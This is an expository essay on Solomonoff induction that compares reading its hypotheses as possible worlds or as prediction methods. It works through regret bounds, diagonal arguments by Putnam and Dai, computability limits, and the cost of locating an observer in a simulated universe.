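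The world reading also fits how people talk about explanation. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, credit Laplace with the observation that a string of a hundred 1s seems much more likely to come from some simple process than from chance. The six-bit copier from the first example, which stands for a fair coin, contributes 2^-106 to the probability of this string. A 20-bit program that prints only 1s would contribute 2^-20, which is 2^86 times as much.

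McCarthy himself came to doubt that sequence prediction was a good model of intelligence. In *Roofs and Boxes* (1998), he argues that an intelligent system has to know about objects in the world, not only its past sensations, even if its only goal is to predict future sensations. A supporter of the world reading could accept this, because the hypotheses include programs that simulate objects. One of these programs may be the shortest way to account for the sensations, although it would also have to specify which simulated events the observer sees.

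Supporters differ on how much it matters whether the hypotheses describe possible worlds. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, an online tutorial, presents the theory as the closest thing its authors have found to "a recipe for finding truth". Rathmanner and Hutter describe posteriors as degrees of belief in hypotheses about the world, but concede that only the predictions matter for purely practical purposes. They write that people find models satisfying, even though science often revises or overturns them.

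Even someone who wants the truth has to choose a list of hypotheses first. The three-machine example showed that M does not determine this list, so "the probability that the world is like this" has no definite value until we choose one.

### If no program generates the data

The convergence theorem requires a computable source, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. The source can be random, like a fair coin.

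Sterkenburg objects that this makes computability an assumption about the world, even if a very general one. Anyone who calls the method universal on these grounds has to hold that we will only ever meet data from computable sources. He finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable. Hutter replies that the class of computable measures is very large and that a physical system outside it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every effective procedure. Such a system would surprise many people, but this does not rule it out. If the thesis is only about procedures that people can follow, it does not apply to nature.

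Hutter's better reply is that M can work well even when the source is not computable. Suppose a coin lands on 1 with a probability θ close to one half, and no program can calculate the digits of θ. The true source is then not on M's list. But the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule is computable and learns the bias of any coin, and M dominates the rule's measure. M's expected cumulative relative entropy from the true source therefore exceeds the rule's by at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the rule's measure, up to a constant.

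For a million tosses, the rule's total is less than 7. If its measure has a complexity of 50 bits, M's total is less than 7 + 34.7, or about 42, ignoring the constant. The same inequality then limits the expected sum of squared errors to about 21 over the million tosses. Unlike the bound for computable sources, this one grows with the number of tosses, but only logarithmically. Hutter extends the argument to any source that some computable predictor can learn, in the sense that the predictor's average relative entropy per bit goes to zero.

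Some sources fall outside this result too, such as a world that produces the sequence used earlier to show that M is not computable. That sequence always goes against M's forecasts, so they never improve, and no computable predictor can learn it either.

For the coin with an incomputable bias, Hutter's reply justifies M's forecasts but not the world reading's explanation of them. No hypothesis on the list gives the coin its exact bias, so a hypothesis's posterior weight cannot be the probability that it is true. The (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule helps M because it forecasts the tosses well, even though it does not describe the coin.

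## Hypotheses as prediction methods

A rule can deserve weight for forecasting well even if it describes nothing, and Solomonoff had built a predictor on this idea by 1964. The last of the four models in his paper is a weighted mean of the probabilities given by "all possible probability evaluation methods" (quoted in Sterkenburg). He counted only computable methods as possible. He expected that on a very long string almost all the weight would go to the best method, so the mean would forecast at least about as well as any other method and much better than most.

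Solomonoff also thought it plausible that this model was equivalent to one or more of the others, which start from inputs to a machine. Sterkenburg finds some of the models too vaguely stated to prove or disprove this. The theorem of Wood and colleagues establishes the equivalence for the modern definitions, with one predictor in the pool for each lower semicomputable semimeasure.

### Turning the mixture into a pool

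The rewriting takes two lines of algebra. Start with a mixture ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x), and write pᵢ(b | x) = μᵢ(xb)/μᵢ(x) for the probability that the i-th measure gives to b as the next bit. The mixture's own forecast is ξ(xb)/ξ(x). If we multiply and divide each term of the sum by μᵢ(x), we get

ξ(b | x) = Σ [wᵢ μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)] × pᵢ(b | x).

The quantities in square brackets add up to 1, so the mixture's forecast is a weighted average of the individual forecasts. Call the bracket wᵢ(x), the current weight of predictor i. When the next bit b arrives, the weight becomes

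wᵢ(xb) = wᵢ(x) × pᵢ(b | x) / ξ(b | x).

We multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred, then divide by the pool's average probability for that bit so that the weights still add up to 1. A predictor gains weight whenever it assigned that bit a higher probability than the pool's average.

The earlier mixture gave weight 1/2 each to a source of 0s and a fair coin. Suppose the data are 000. Before the first bit, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 3/4. The rule "always 0" gives it a probability of 1, so the rule's weight rises to 2/3 after the first bit, 4/5 after the second and 8/9 after the third. On the world reading, 8/9 is our degree of belief that the source will never print a 1, but on the prediction reading it is the weight of the rule "always 0" in the next forecast.

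We could run the same procedure on a panel of people who each announce a probability every morning. The procedure uses only their announcements, so we would not need to know how they arrived at them or assume that any of them understands the source.

Methods and measures don't match exactly, because a method can still give a forecast where the corresponding measure leaves it undefined. For example, one rule forecasts a 1 with probability one half for the first bit, and after that with exactly the frequency of 1s so far. After a single 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 100%. If a 0 comes instead, the rule forecasts one half for the third bit. But the corresponding measure gives the string 10 probability zero, so its next forecast would be zero divided by zero, and the predictor drops out of the pool for good. Sterkenburg notes that this does no harm as long as some predictors always remain,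 as they do in M.

### The regret bound

We can compare predictors on a sequence by their log loss. The log loss of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 1, 10% gives about 3.3, and 0% gives an infinite loss. The probabilities a predictor gives to the successive bits of a string x multiply to μᵢ(x), the probability it gives to the whole string, so its losses add up to −log₂ μᵢ(x).

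The mixture's regret against predictor i is its total loss minus i's:

−log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μᵢ(x) = log₂ (μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)).

By dominance, ξ(x) is at least wᵢ μᵢ(x), so the ratio μᵢ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/wᵢ and the regret is at most −log₂ wᵢ. This bound holds for every string x, without averaging over possible data or assuming anything about a source. The pool can also include semimeasures, since the proof uses only dominance.

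The bound also follows from the fact that no weight can exceed 1. The current weight of i is wᵢ μᵢ(x)/ξ(x), so the regret is the logarithm of the ratio of i's current weight to its initial weight, or the number of times i's weight has doubled. For example, a predictor that starts with weight one half can double its weight only once.

Suppose the pool has two predictors with equal weights. Over ten bits, the first gives each bit that occurs a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each one 0.5.

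| Bits seen | Weight of the first predictor | Mixture's regret against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 64.3% | 0.363 |
| 2 | 76.4% | 0.612 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 0.926 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.996 |

After ten bits, the first predictor has a total loss of 1.52, the second 10 and the mixture 2.52. The regret of 0.996 is already close to its limit of 1, so the mixture has incurred almost all the extra loss that comes from not having known which predictor to use.

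Now suppose the first predictor gives only 0.1 to each of the next ten true bits, while the second stays at 0.5. The odds after the first ten bits were about 357 to 1 in favour of the first predictor. Each new bit divides them by five, so the second predictor is ahead after four bits. By the twentieth bit the second predictor's loss is 20 and the mixture's is just under 21, again within the bound. Switching from the first predictor to the second after the tenth bit would have given a loss of only 11.5. The bound compares the mixture with each member of the pool over the whole sequence, so it covers a method that switches only if that method is in the pool. M's pool includes such methods, but they need extra bits to specify when to switch.

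For the mixture with weights 2^-K(ν), the bound on total regret relative to ν is K(ν). If a method has a 1,000-bit description, the mixture's total regret relative to it is at most 1,000, so the average regret per bit is at most 1 after 1,000 bits and 0.001 after a million. The guarantee is not much help if that method matters to us and we can't wait for a million bits.

### When no hypothesis is true

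Sterkenburg suggests the example of a pool of biased coins used to predict a source in which each bit depends on the one before. For example, suppose that a 1 is followed by another 1 95% of the time, and a 0 by another 0 80% of the time. In the long run, 80% of the bits are then 1s. The pool gives equal weight to nine coins, whose probabilities of producing a 1 are 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

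All nine hypotheses are false, because each coin treats the bits as independent and the source's bits are not. The world reading's convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the regret bound still holds, so the mixture's loss is at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, above that of whichever coin turns out best. This guarantees that the mixture predicts nearly as well as the best coin, but all the coins predict poorly. Over 10,000 bits, the 80% coin has an expected loss of about 7,200, compared with about 3,700 for a predictor that used the source's true probabilities.

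M draws on a far richer set of hypotheses, and the bound still applies when no program could print the data. For example, the data could have a 1 at every even-numbered bit, while the odd-numbered bits record, in order, whether each program on a list of all programs that need no input eventually halts. A program that printed this sequence would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

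One simple method predicts a 1 with certainty for each even-numbered bit and treats the odd-numbered bits as coin tosses. After two million bits, its loss is exactly one million. If its complexity is 60, the mixture's loss is at most 1,000,060. Another method runs each program for a million steps and predicts a 1 with certainty if the program has halted by then. The same mixture's loss exceeds that method's by at most a constant, as it does for every other computable method.

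It does much better on this sequence than these comparisons suggest. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can find out which ones do by running them all side by side until that many have stopped. A program can therefore print the first two million bits if it contains two numbers, the length of the list and the number that halt. These take around 50 bits, and the instructions add a fixed amount. The loss of M over those bits is at most the length of this program. But a longer list needs a new count, so the weight has to pass from one program to the next, and none of them describes the source of the whole sequence.

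### Why the forecasts need not converge

Sterkenburg calls it too strong to require that, on every sequence some predictor in the pool comes to forecast well, the mixture's forecasts approach that predictor's bit by bit. This would be a natural thing to want beyond a bound on total loss.

Bounded regret does not imply that two predictors' forecasts converge. Suppose one predictor gives every true bit a probability of 0.5, while the other alternates between 0.8 and 0.3125. Since 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5, their total losses are equal after every second bit, but their forecasts never get closer together.

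The same thing can happen to two universal predictors. Each has the other in its pool, so their total losses on any sequence differ by at most a constant. Yet whichever universal machine we start with, some other one keeps disagreeing with it on some sequence. Sterkenburg's proof of this uses a sequence built by Hutter and Muchnik that passes every effective test of randomness, and a semimeasure ν designed around that sequence. Take the first machine's mixture ξ and form a second universal mixture,

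ξ′ = γξ + (1 − γ)ν, for some γ between 0 and 1.

Because the sequence is random, the fair coin always keeps at least a fixed share of ξ's weight, so ξ's forecasts stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Whenever the next two bits of the sequence are 01, ν gives the 0 a probability of 100%. At each of these points, ν has given the string so far at least a quarter of the probability that the coin gives it, so ν still has a substantial share of the weight in ξ′. The forecast of ξ′ for that 0 is therefore higher than that of ξ by at least a fixed amount. The pattern 01 occurs infinitely often, so this gap does too. Because of dominance, ν cannot keep all these gains and must lose them on other bits.

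This also counts against the simplest version of what Solomonoff expected in 1964. If the weight always settled on one best method, all universal predictors would eventually make nearly the same forecasts.

The convergence theorem has a weaker counterpart when hypotheses are read as prediction methods. Someone who fully believed the forecasts of one computable predictor in the pool should be certain that the mixture's forecasts will approach them. Sterkenburg points out that the same would seem to hold between any two universal predictors, for someone who fully believed the forecasts of either one. He finds it unclear, though, what such certainty means for semimeasures.

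### Expert advice and meta-induction

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name *prediction with expert advice*. The experts can be people, programs or anything else that issues forecasts, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the best of them on every sequence. With N equally weighted experts, the regret under log loss is at most log₂ N, so the bound is less than 10 for 1,000 experts and rises by 1 each time their number doubles. An infinite pool cannot have equal weights. Solomonoff's weights are one way to divide the total weight among its members, and they give the smallest regret bounds to the methods that are easiest to describe.

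The philosophical use of this idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who argued in the 1930s that induction will succeed if any method can. His rule was to estimate an event's long-run frequency by the frequency observed so far. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels for a path with his stick because he has no other way out.

One objection to Reichenbach's rule was that some sequences have no long-run frequency but are still easy to predict, such as one 0, then two 1s, then four 0s, then eight 1s and so on. Reichenbach replied that a method that predicted such a sequence would have a high frequency of success, so by his rule we should rely on it. He never worked this out in detail. Sterkenburg doubts that one rule can both estimate frequencies in the data and judge the methods that predict the data.

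Gerhard Schurz's *meta-induction* applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. Sterkenburg notes that results about expert advice are central to it. These results hold without assuming that nature is uniform. They show that relying on methods that have predicted well so far works nearly as well as using the best available method, though even that method may be a poor one. They don't settle whether M's pool contains every method worth comparing M with.

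### Worlds as one kind of method

Christopher King makes the most direct case for reading the hypotheses as prediction methods in *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. King had thought Solomonoff induction somewhat arbitrary because it seemed to assign 100% probability to the universe being computable. He changed his mind when he decided that only our methods of reasoning have to be computable, and he now calls the hypotheses "possible maps instead of possible territories".

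His argument relies on the regret bound, which he derives through data compression. Any computable predictor D can be turned into a code that represents a string x in about −log₂ D(x) bits, where D(x) is the probability D assigns to x. A program consisting of the decoder followed by the coded string prints x, so M dominates D.

King adds that this reverses the usual argument from simplicity, because we can justify Solomonoff induction without assuming Occam's razor and then defend the razor as an informal version of it. This goes too far, since the regret bound holds for any positive weights, including ones that give some long programs more weight than some short ones. Favoring short programs only determines which methods get the better bounds.

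To show how the method reading handles an uncomputable world, King imagines an orb in space that emits the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses. Bob, a human, has calculated the first two digits and found that they match the orb's. He believes that the orb is emitting Chaitin's constant, a hypothesis that Alice, who uses Solomonoff induction, cannot express as a program. But this belief does not help him predict the next digit, because he cannot compute that digit either. Unlike the list of halting programs, the digits are random in the technical sense, so neither Bob nor Alice can do much better than guess.

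Bob then uses the digits to work out which theorems mathematicians will prove. A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction would treat these successes as a coincidence. King replied that a program can treat the digits as coin tosses when forecasting them and still use them to forecast something else. If this works for Bob, his method is in Alice's pool and will gain weight. In a simpler case they discussed, two orbs emit the same digits. A program that copies each digit from the first orb as its forecast for the second soon has more weight than one that treats both as coin tosses, although neither program can forecast the first orb.

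In the comments, King also argues that the method reading is easier to think with. It is easier to predict what a friend will say next by looking for simple methods that have worked so far. Hardly anyone looks for the simplest model of the entire universe that fits the friend's past remarks. Simulating a whole universe is also a prediction method, so King thinks we lose no generality by talking about methods.

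He is right about that, but the translation also works in reverse. We can multiply the forecasts of any method in the pool to get a measure, and describe that measure as a world in which bits occur with those probabilities. So neither reading is more general. The method reading does have an advantage, because with it we never have to believe in a world whose only known feature is that its bits match someone's forecasts.

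King suggests using the pool of methods to decide whether to copy the reasoning of people who win the lottery. Suppose the chance of winning is one in ten million. A method that named the winning number in advance scores about 23 bits better than one that treats all numbers as equally likely. If the method's description had to include the number, that added about 23 bits to its length, which cancels the gain. A short rule that picked out the number without containing it would deserve more attention.

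Another commenter complained that Solomonoff induction overfits because it keeps only hypotheses that reproduce the past perfectly, down to the noise in a camera image, when a simpler theory with a looser fit might predict better. Deterministic programs do have to reproduce the past perfectly, but the pool also contains predictors that give probabilities. The first predictor in the ten-bit example was never certain of any bit, yet it ended with nearly all the weight. A good method can treat the noise as coin tosses and predict it no worse than its competitors do.

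A further objection in the comments, which is harder to answer, is that the guarantee is only relative. If all human reasoning is poor at predicting something, a guarantee of predicting it about as well is of little use.

### Why use Bayes's rule without beliefs?

On the world reading, we use Bayes's rule to revise degrees of belief. Sterkenburg points out that this reason for using it may not apply if the weights are not beliefs. We could adjust the weights in a pool of predictors in other ways, so we need some reason to multiply each weight by the probability that its predictor gave to the data.

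He answers that this rule gives the regret bound for log loss. Some obvious alternatives fail to give this bound. If we never changed the weights in the ten-bit example, the pool would give every true bit a probability of 0.7, and its regret would be 3.6 after ten bits and grow by 0.36 with each further bit. Giving all the weight to the predictor with the lowest loss so far can make the loss infinite. Suppose the pool contains "always 1" and a fair coin, and the data are ten 1s followed by a 0. "Always 1" leads after ten bits, so this rule gives the 0 no probability. Bayes's rule still gives the coin a weight of 1/1,025 at that point. After the 0, the mixture's total loss is 12 and the coin's is 11, so the mixture's regret is exactly 1.

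This defence depends on the log loss, so we also need a reason to score forecasts that way, and Sterkenburg gives a mathematical one. A loss is *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Among smooth proper losses, essentially only the log loss makes a predictor's total loss depend solely on the probability it gave to the whole string. This property let us turn dominance into a regret bound in one step.

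People may have good reasons to score forecasts by something other than log loss. A shopkeeper deciding whether to stock umbrellas might care about the money lost through a wrong decision, which is never infinite, as log loss can be. Sterkenburg notes that a comparable guarantee may be unattainable for other losses, and that where it is attainable, the forecasts must be combined differently, using an update rule that generalises Bayes's. This rule multiplies each predictor's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the predictor's loss. Under log loss, the factor is 2 to the power of minus the loss, which equals the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so the rule reduces to Bayes's.

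## Whether computability limits nature or predictors

The convergence theorem requires the source of the data to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. The regret bound holds for any source, but it only covers comparisons with predictors whose forecasts a program can calculate. Leaving a hypothesis off the list therefore assumes that nature never works that way if the hypotheses are possible worlds, or that nobody can forecast that way if they are prediction methods.

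### Schervish's remark and Reichenbach's strategy

Sterkenburg explains why we might limit predictors instead of nature by quoting the statistician Mark Schervish. Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

Most possible biases of a coin are incomputable, because there are far more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are programs. The philosopher Colin Howson objects that we cannot simply ignore these possibilities. But the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule allows for all of them, and anyone can calculate its forecasts. The statistician Philip Dawid thought it reasonable to claim that "any possible statistical analysis, formal or informal, must be computable".

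Turing's work also better supports a limit on predictors than a limit on nature. He analysed what a human clerk could calculate by following rules, and his student Robin Gandy later extended the analysis to mechanical devices. Neither analysis covers everything that physical processes can do.

But if prediction methods may consult physical processes, the claim that they are all computable becomes a claim about nature again. During the 2010 World Cup, an octopus called Paul forecast football results by choosing between two food containers, and Sterkenburg asks whether Paul counts as a computable predictor. We can partly solve this problem by adding Paul's choices to the data. "Forecast whatever Paul chose" is then a short computable rule, and it gains weight if Paul does well. This works only if our predictor receives all the data its rivals use.

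If we accept that computability limits predictors, we can use Reichenbach's strategy of succeeding wherever any method can. For him, success meant finding the long-run frequency of an event. His rule finds this frequency whenever it exists, so no method can succeed where his fails. Here, success means a low total log loss. If some computable predictor has a low loss on a sequence, the regret bound guarantees that the mixture's loss is at most a constant higher. If every computable predictor does badly, the mixture may do badly too, but no predictor we could have used would have done well.

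Sterkenburg considers this a promising interpretation of Solomonoff induction. It fits Solomonoff's stated aim of a model that, given enough data, is at least as good as any other that someone may propose. But it requires the mixture itself to be a method, since Reichenbach wanted to justify something that people could do.

### Berry's paradox and the aim of a universal prior

Someone who doubts that nature is computable might instead look for a prior that also covers incomputable worlds. Dai (2009) argues in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a discussion on a logic mailing list, that no such prior can cover everything. The argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words defines". That phrase itself has under twenty words, so it seems to define the number after all.

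Let P be any well-defined probability distribution over the whole numbers, and let x be the first number to which P gives a probability below 1 in 10^1,000. That description of x is short, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does. Therefore no such P is universal.

Abram Demski, another member of the list, asked whether the paradox depends on letting description length alone determine probabilities. Dai replied with a version that needs only dominance. For each n, he takes the first number whose probability under P is below a threshold that shrinks extremely fast as n grows. A distribution P′ gives that number a probability of 1/3^n and otherwise follows P, scaled so that the total is 1. The ratio of P′ to P at these numbers grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′. Defining P′ may take a slightly richer language than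 defining P, but we can repeat the argument in any language.

The same argument applies to M. Consider the first string, in order of length, to which M gives a probability below 2^-1,000. Every program that prints this string has more than 1,000 bits, because a program of 1,000 bits or fewer would by itself add at least 2^-1,000 to the probability. Our one-sentence definition of the string is not a program, because to carry it out we would have to know that M's value for the string stays below the threshold, and we can never learn this from estimates that only rise. A string can therefore have a short definition without having a short program, and M favours strings with short programs.

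Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, took the method reading and answered that using the universal prior does not require assuming a computable universe. "It's trying to beat any computable probability distribution you could put over the universe," he wrote. People can think about incomputable systems, but if their reasoning is computable, their forecasts are already in the mixture. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat M at prediction, but wondered about a human whose thinking used incomputable physics. Demski pointed out that other incomputable distributions dominate M, so M is not the only distribution that meets Yudkowsky's aim.

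Dai then proposed a contest in which each player names the next bit and scores a point for being right. An adversary with more than computable powers simulates a player who always names the bit to which M gives the higher probability, then makes the other bit come up, so that player never scores. A simple program that always names 0 scores whenever M gives 1 the higher probability. This happens infinitely often, because if M gave 0 the higher probability at every step after some point, the rest of the sequence would be all 1s, and M would eventually give 1 the higher probability.

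Yudkowsky replied that we should score probabilities rather than guesses. By log loss, M's regret is bounded even here, and its forecasts approach 50%. We can check this with the six-bit copier from the first example, which forecasts like a fair coin. M's total loss can be at most six more than the coin's. On this sequence M never gives the correct bit more than 50%, so its excess loss over the coin never shrinks. Each time M gives the correct bit 40% or less, the excess grows by at least 0.32, so this can happen at most 18 times.

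Dai also found an example without an adversary. The data are runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), .... BB(n), the *busy beaver* function, is roughly the largest number that an n-bit program can print before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. A bet on 1 always pays 2^-100, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A human can work out that the 0s are too rare to be worth betting on, and always bet on 1. But M gives a 0 a probability above 2^-100 at points that are easy to describe, such as when the current run is twice as long as the last one. An agent that relies on M therefore bets on 0 at these points, and after the first few runs it is always wrong there. Each mistake loses only 2^-100, but there are infinitely many of them. So Yudkowsky's answer works for forecasts scored by log loss, but not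 for every decision based on them.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam required an ideal prediction method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

The proof applies the construction that showed M to be incomputable to any computable predictor. Each bit of the sequence is 0 if the predictor assigns 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that comes up. But the sequence is computable, because it can be produced by running the predictor and applying this rule.

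The table shows what happens to the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule.

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The bits alternate forever, but the rule never learns this simple pattern. Its log loss is at least 1 per bit, while a method that predicts alternating bits, starting with a 1, has no loss. The rule's regret therefore grows without limit.

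We could improve the rule by mixing it with the alternating method, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence that defeats the new predictor. A program for that sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for writing the bit it does not favour. The sequence that defeats a predictor is therefore never much more complex than the predictor itself. (A program may be able to calculate a forecast only to any desired accuracy, and then we may be unable to tell whether it is exactly one half. But we can always find a bit with a probability below 0.6, which is enough for the argument.)

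The argument applies to both readings. Any computable predictor will fail to converge on some computable source and will do much worse than some computable method.

Carnap, whose inductive logic was Putnam's target, responded by giving up the demand that a method detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law about the items in prime-numbered positions, and Sterkenburg reports that Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap was willing to consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Solomonoff induction instead keeps the demand to detect every computable pattern and gives up the requirement that the method itself be computable.

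Putnam thought that scientists could meet both demands in another way, by using the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and replacing it when it fails. This method finds the right computable hypothesis if someone eventually proposes it. But Kelly, Juhl and Glymour objected in 1994 that the method relies on outside help. No computable process can propose all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, and Carnap's methods could use the same help if allowed. Sterkenburg concludes that either science cannot discover some computable patterns or science is itself incomputable, and he finds both dubious.

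### How semimeasures avoid the argument

Mathematicians already knew of a similar problem with ordinary functions. No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number without also listing some that don't. Suppose a program could, and call the functions on its list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always gives an answer, so it should be on the list. But g differs from every fₙ at n, so it can't be.

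The problem disappears if we also allow programs that run forever on some inputs. We can list all programs, and one universal program can simulate all the others. The function g may now be on the list. If it is fₖ, then fₖ(k) never gives an answer, and neither does g(k), so there is no contradiction.

Sterkenburg presents the move from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures as the same escape. A machine that stops printing partway through a sequence is like a program that gives no answer for some inputs. Once we allow such machines, we can list them all, and their mixture M belongs to the class it dominates. The sequence that always goes against M's forecasts is not a problem, because no program prints it.

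This seems to be what Reichenbach's strategy needs. If the possible methods are those that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, M is one of them, and its regret relative to each of the others is bounded. Solomonoff induction would then be a possible method that does about as well as any other.

### Why forecasts cannot avoid it

The problem is that we predict with the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is not lower semicomputable even though M(x1) and M(x) both are. Leike and Hutter proved this in 2015. Sterkenburg later gave a simpler proof that uses Putnam's original version of the diagonal argument.

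Suppose the ratio were lower semicomputable. Then whenever M's forecast for a 1 was above one half, we could eventually find out, because an estimate that can only rise stays above one half once it gets there. We could use this to build a sequence as follows.

We estimate M's forecast after each of the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, and keep improving those estimates. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so M learns it, and we must eventually find a string after which M gives another 1 a probability above one half. We add a 0 to that string, then extend the result with more and more 1s in the same way. The new string followed by 1s forever is also computable, so we must again find a point where M gives another 1 a probability above one half. We add a 0 there too, and repeat the process.

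The resulting sequence consists of runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and before each 0, M gave more than half the probability to a 1. So M's forecasts never converge on this sequence. But they converge on every computable sequence, and the program we just described prints this one. The ratio therefore cannot be lower semicomputable.

Because the forecasts are only limit computable, an estimate above one half may later fall below it. We can never be sure when to write a 0, so the construction no longer gives us a program.

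Sterkenburg shows that we also can't find a best method by counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible one. A limit-computable predictor is one that a program could calculate if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. With such an oracle, we can run Putnam's original construction against any limit-computable predictor. The resulting sequence is itself limit computable, so some other predictor in the class forecasts it perfectly. Restricting the class to predictors with lower semicomputable forecasts does not help, because the best of them would need to learn all computable sequences, and the construction with runs of 1s defeats every candidate.

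Stronger oracles do not help either. We could add a second oracle that answers halting questions about programs that use the first, then a third for programs that use the second, and so on. At each level, one of the two constructions rules out a best predictor.

The remaining claim is that M is optimal among predictors whose underlying semimeasures are lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg says this class hardly looks like a natural description of the possible methods. Suppose you used M to forecast tomorrow's weather. You could improve your estimate all night, but eventually you would have to stop and announce a number. If a program can decide when you stop, your forecasts are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. Otherwise, you are not following a method that a computer could carry out.

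### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff induction often say that we can approximate M, for example by limiting the number of steps each program may run. They also have an answer to the complaint that M depends on the choice of universal machine. Whatever computable source the data come from, the forecasts of any two versions of M converge to the source's probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other. (The sequences on which two versions keep disagreeing have probability zero under every computable source.)

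The philosopher Sven Neth argues that we cannot both rely on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless and use computable approximations of M. Sterkenburg, who reports the argument, explains that a computable approximation loses M's guarantee of learning every computable source. Two approximations may therefore never agree, even on data from a computable source, so the choice of machine may matter forever. To rely on convergence, we would have to use M itself, which nobody can calculate.

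Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some universal machine and some limit on the calculation. We can choose a machine on which the limited calculation reaches only that predictor. So the (n + 1)/(t + 2) rule and the rule "expect the opposite of the last bit" are both approximations of M. On alternating bits, the first rule's predictions stay close to 50%, while the second rule always gives the correct next bit a probability of 100%.

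Better approximations would agree on alternating bits. We could also raise the time limit as the data grow, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. But if a program sets the limits, the procedure is still a single computable predictor, and there is some computable sequence it never learns to predict. A second procedure could learn that sequence, and the two would then disagree on it forever.

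### What remains of the claim to optimality

M's regret bound relative to computable predictors holds despite the diagonal arguments, even on the sequence that always goes against M's forecasts. M loses at least 1 per bit on that sequence, so every computable predictor's total loss is at least the number of bits minus a constant, which is not much better than a fair coin. Yudkowsky's claim about beating computable distributions holds in this form. But M is not computable, so we cannot call it the best method that anyone could use.

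We could also give up the claim that M is optimal and say only that it learns every computable source. This returns us to the world reading, and the predictor no longer has to be computable for the claim to be true. But Sterkenburg asks why we would then prefer M to the mixture of computable measures alone. That mixture loses no probability, and it assumes only that the source is computable, which is easier to understand than a source described by a semimeasure. The technical reason for including semimeasures was that we can approximate M's values from below, but we can't approximate its forecasts that way.

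Another reply is that an ideal need not be one of the things we compare with it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka made a similar point in 1965. If Putnam is right that an optimal strategy cannot be computable, we can hardly object that a proposed optimal strategy is incomputable.

The same thing happens with much smaller pools, such as the pool of all predictors whose t-th forecast takes at most some fixed multiple of t² steps. We can list suitable programs by stopping any calculation that takes too long, and their mixture is computable. But the mixture cannot be in the pool. If it were, the pool would also contain the method that runs the mixture and predicts with certainty the bit the mixture does not favour, since this takes hardly any extra time. The mixture's regret would then grow without limit on the sequence that method predicts perfectly, which contradicts the regret bound. So the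 mixture must be slower than the predictors it combines. Dawid observed something similar about such combinations in general, and nobody thinks this makes them useless as a standard for the members of the pool.

Given enough time, however, we can compute the mixture over the smaller pool. We can't compute M, so its value as an ideal depends on what we gain by trying to approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks we gain very little. The theory gives us no way to choose which version of M to aim for or to identify which approximations will predict well soon, and no approximation keeps the guarantee that made M attractive. He thinks the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that people who build predictors would do better to consider which assumptions their methods make and when those assumptions are appropriate.

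## From a simulated world to one observer's data

A program gets weight only if it prints the observer's data. Simulating a universe, however detailed, does not by itself put anything on the output tape, so the program must also locate the observer in that universe and print what the observer sees, in the right order and format.

### What it costs to find the observer

We can divide such a program into the laws of its universe, the initial state, and the read-out rule, which picks the observer's data out of the simulated world. Nobody knows how long each part would be, but suppose they take 600, 100 and 300 bits. The program then has 1,000 bits and a weight of 2^-1,000. The read-out rule alone reduces the weight by a factor of 2^300, although it changes nothing that happens in the universe. We assume here that nobody in the simulation tries to influence what the program prints.

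If the laws involve chance, the machine reads further coin tosses from its tape as the simulation runs. The program contributes to M(x) 2^-1,000 times the probability that the simulated observer sees x. Chance events that don't affect the observer's data do not reduce this contribution, because the machine prints the same data whatever their outcomes, and the weights of the corresponding tapes add up.

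A universe can have a much shorter description than some of the things in it. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) discusses the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that our universe may contain almost no information. If the initial state and the laws are simple, a short program can calculate the universe's present quantum state from them and the time elapsed. On Tegmark's view, that state includes every outcome of every quantum event, but a person's records contain only one outcome of each. Like a record of coin tosses, those records need a long description even if the process that produced them is simple.

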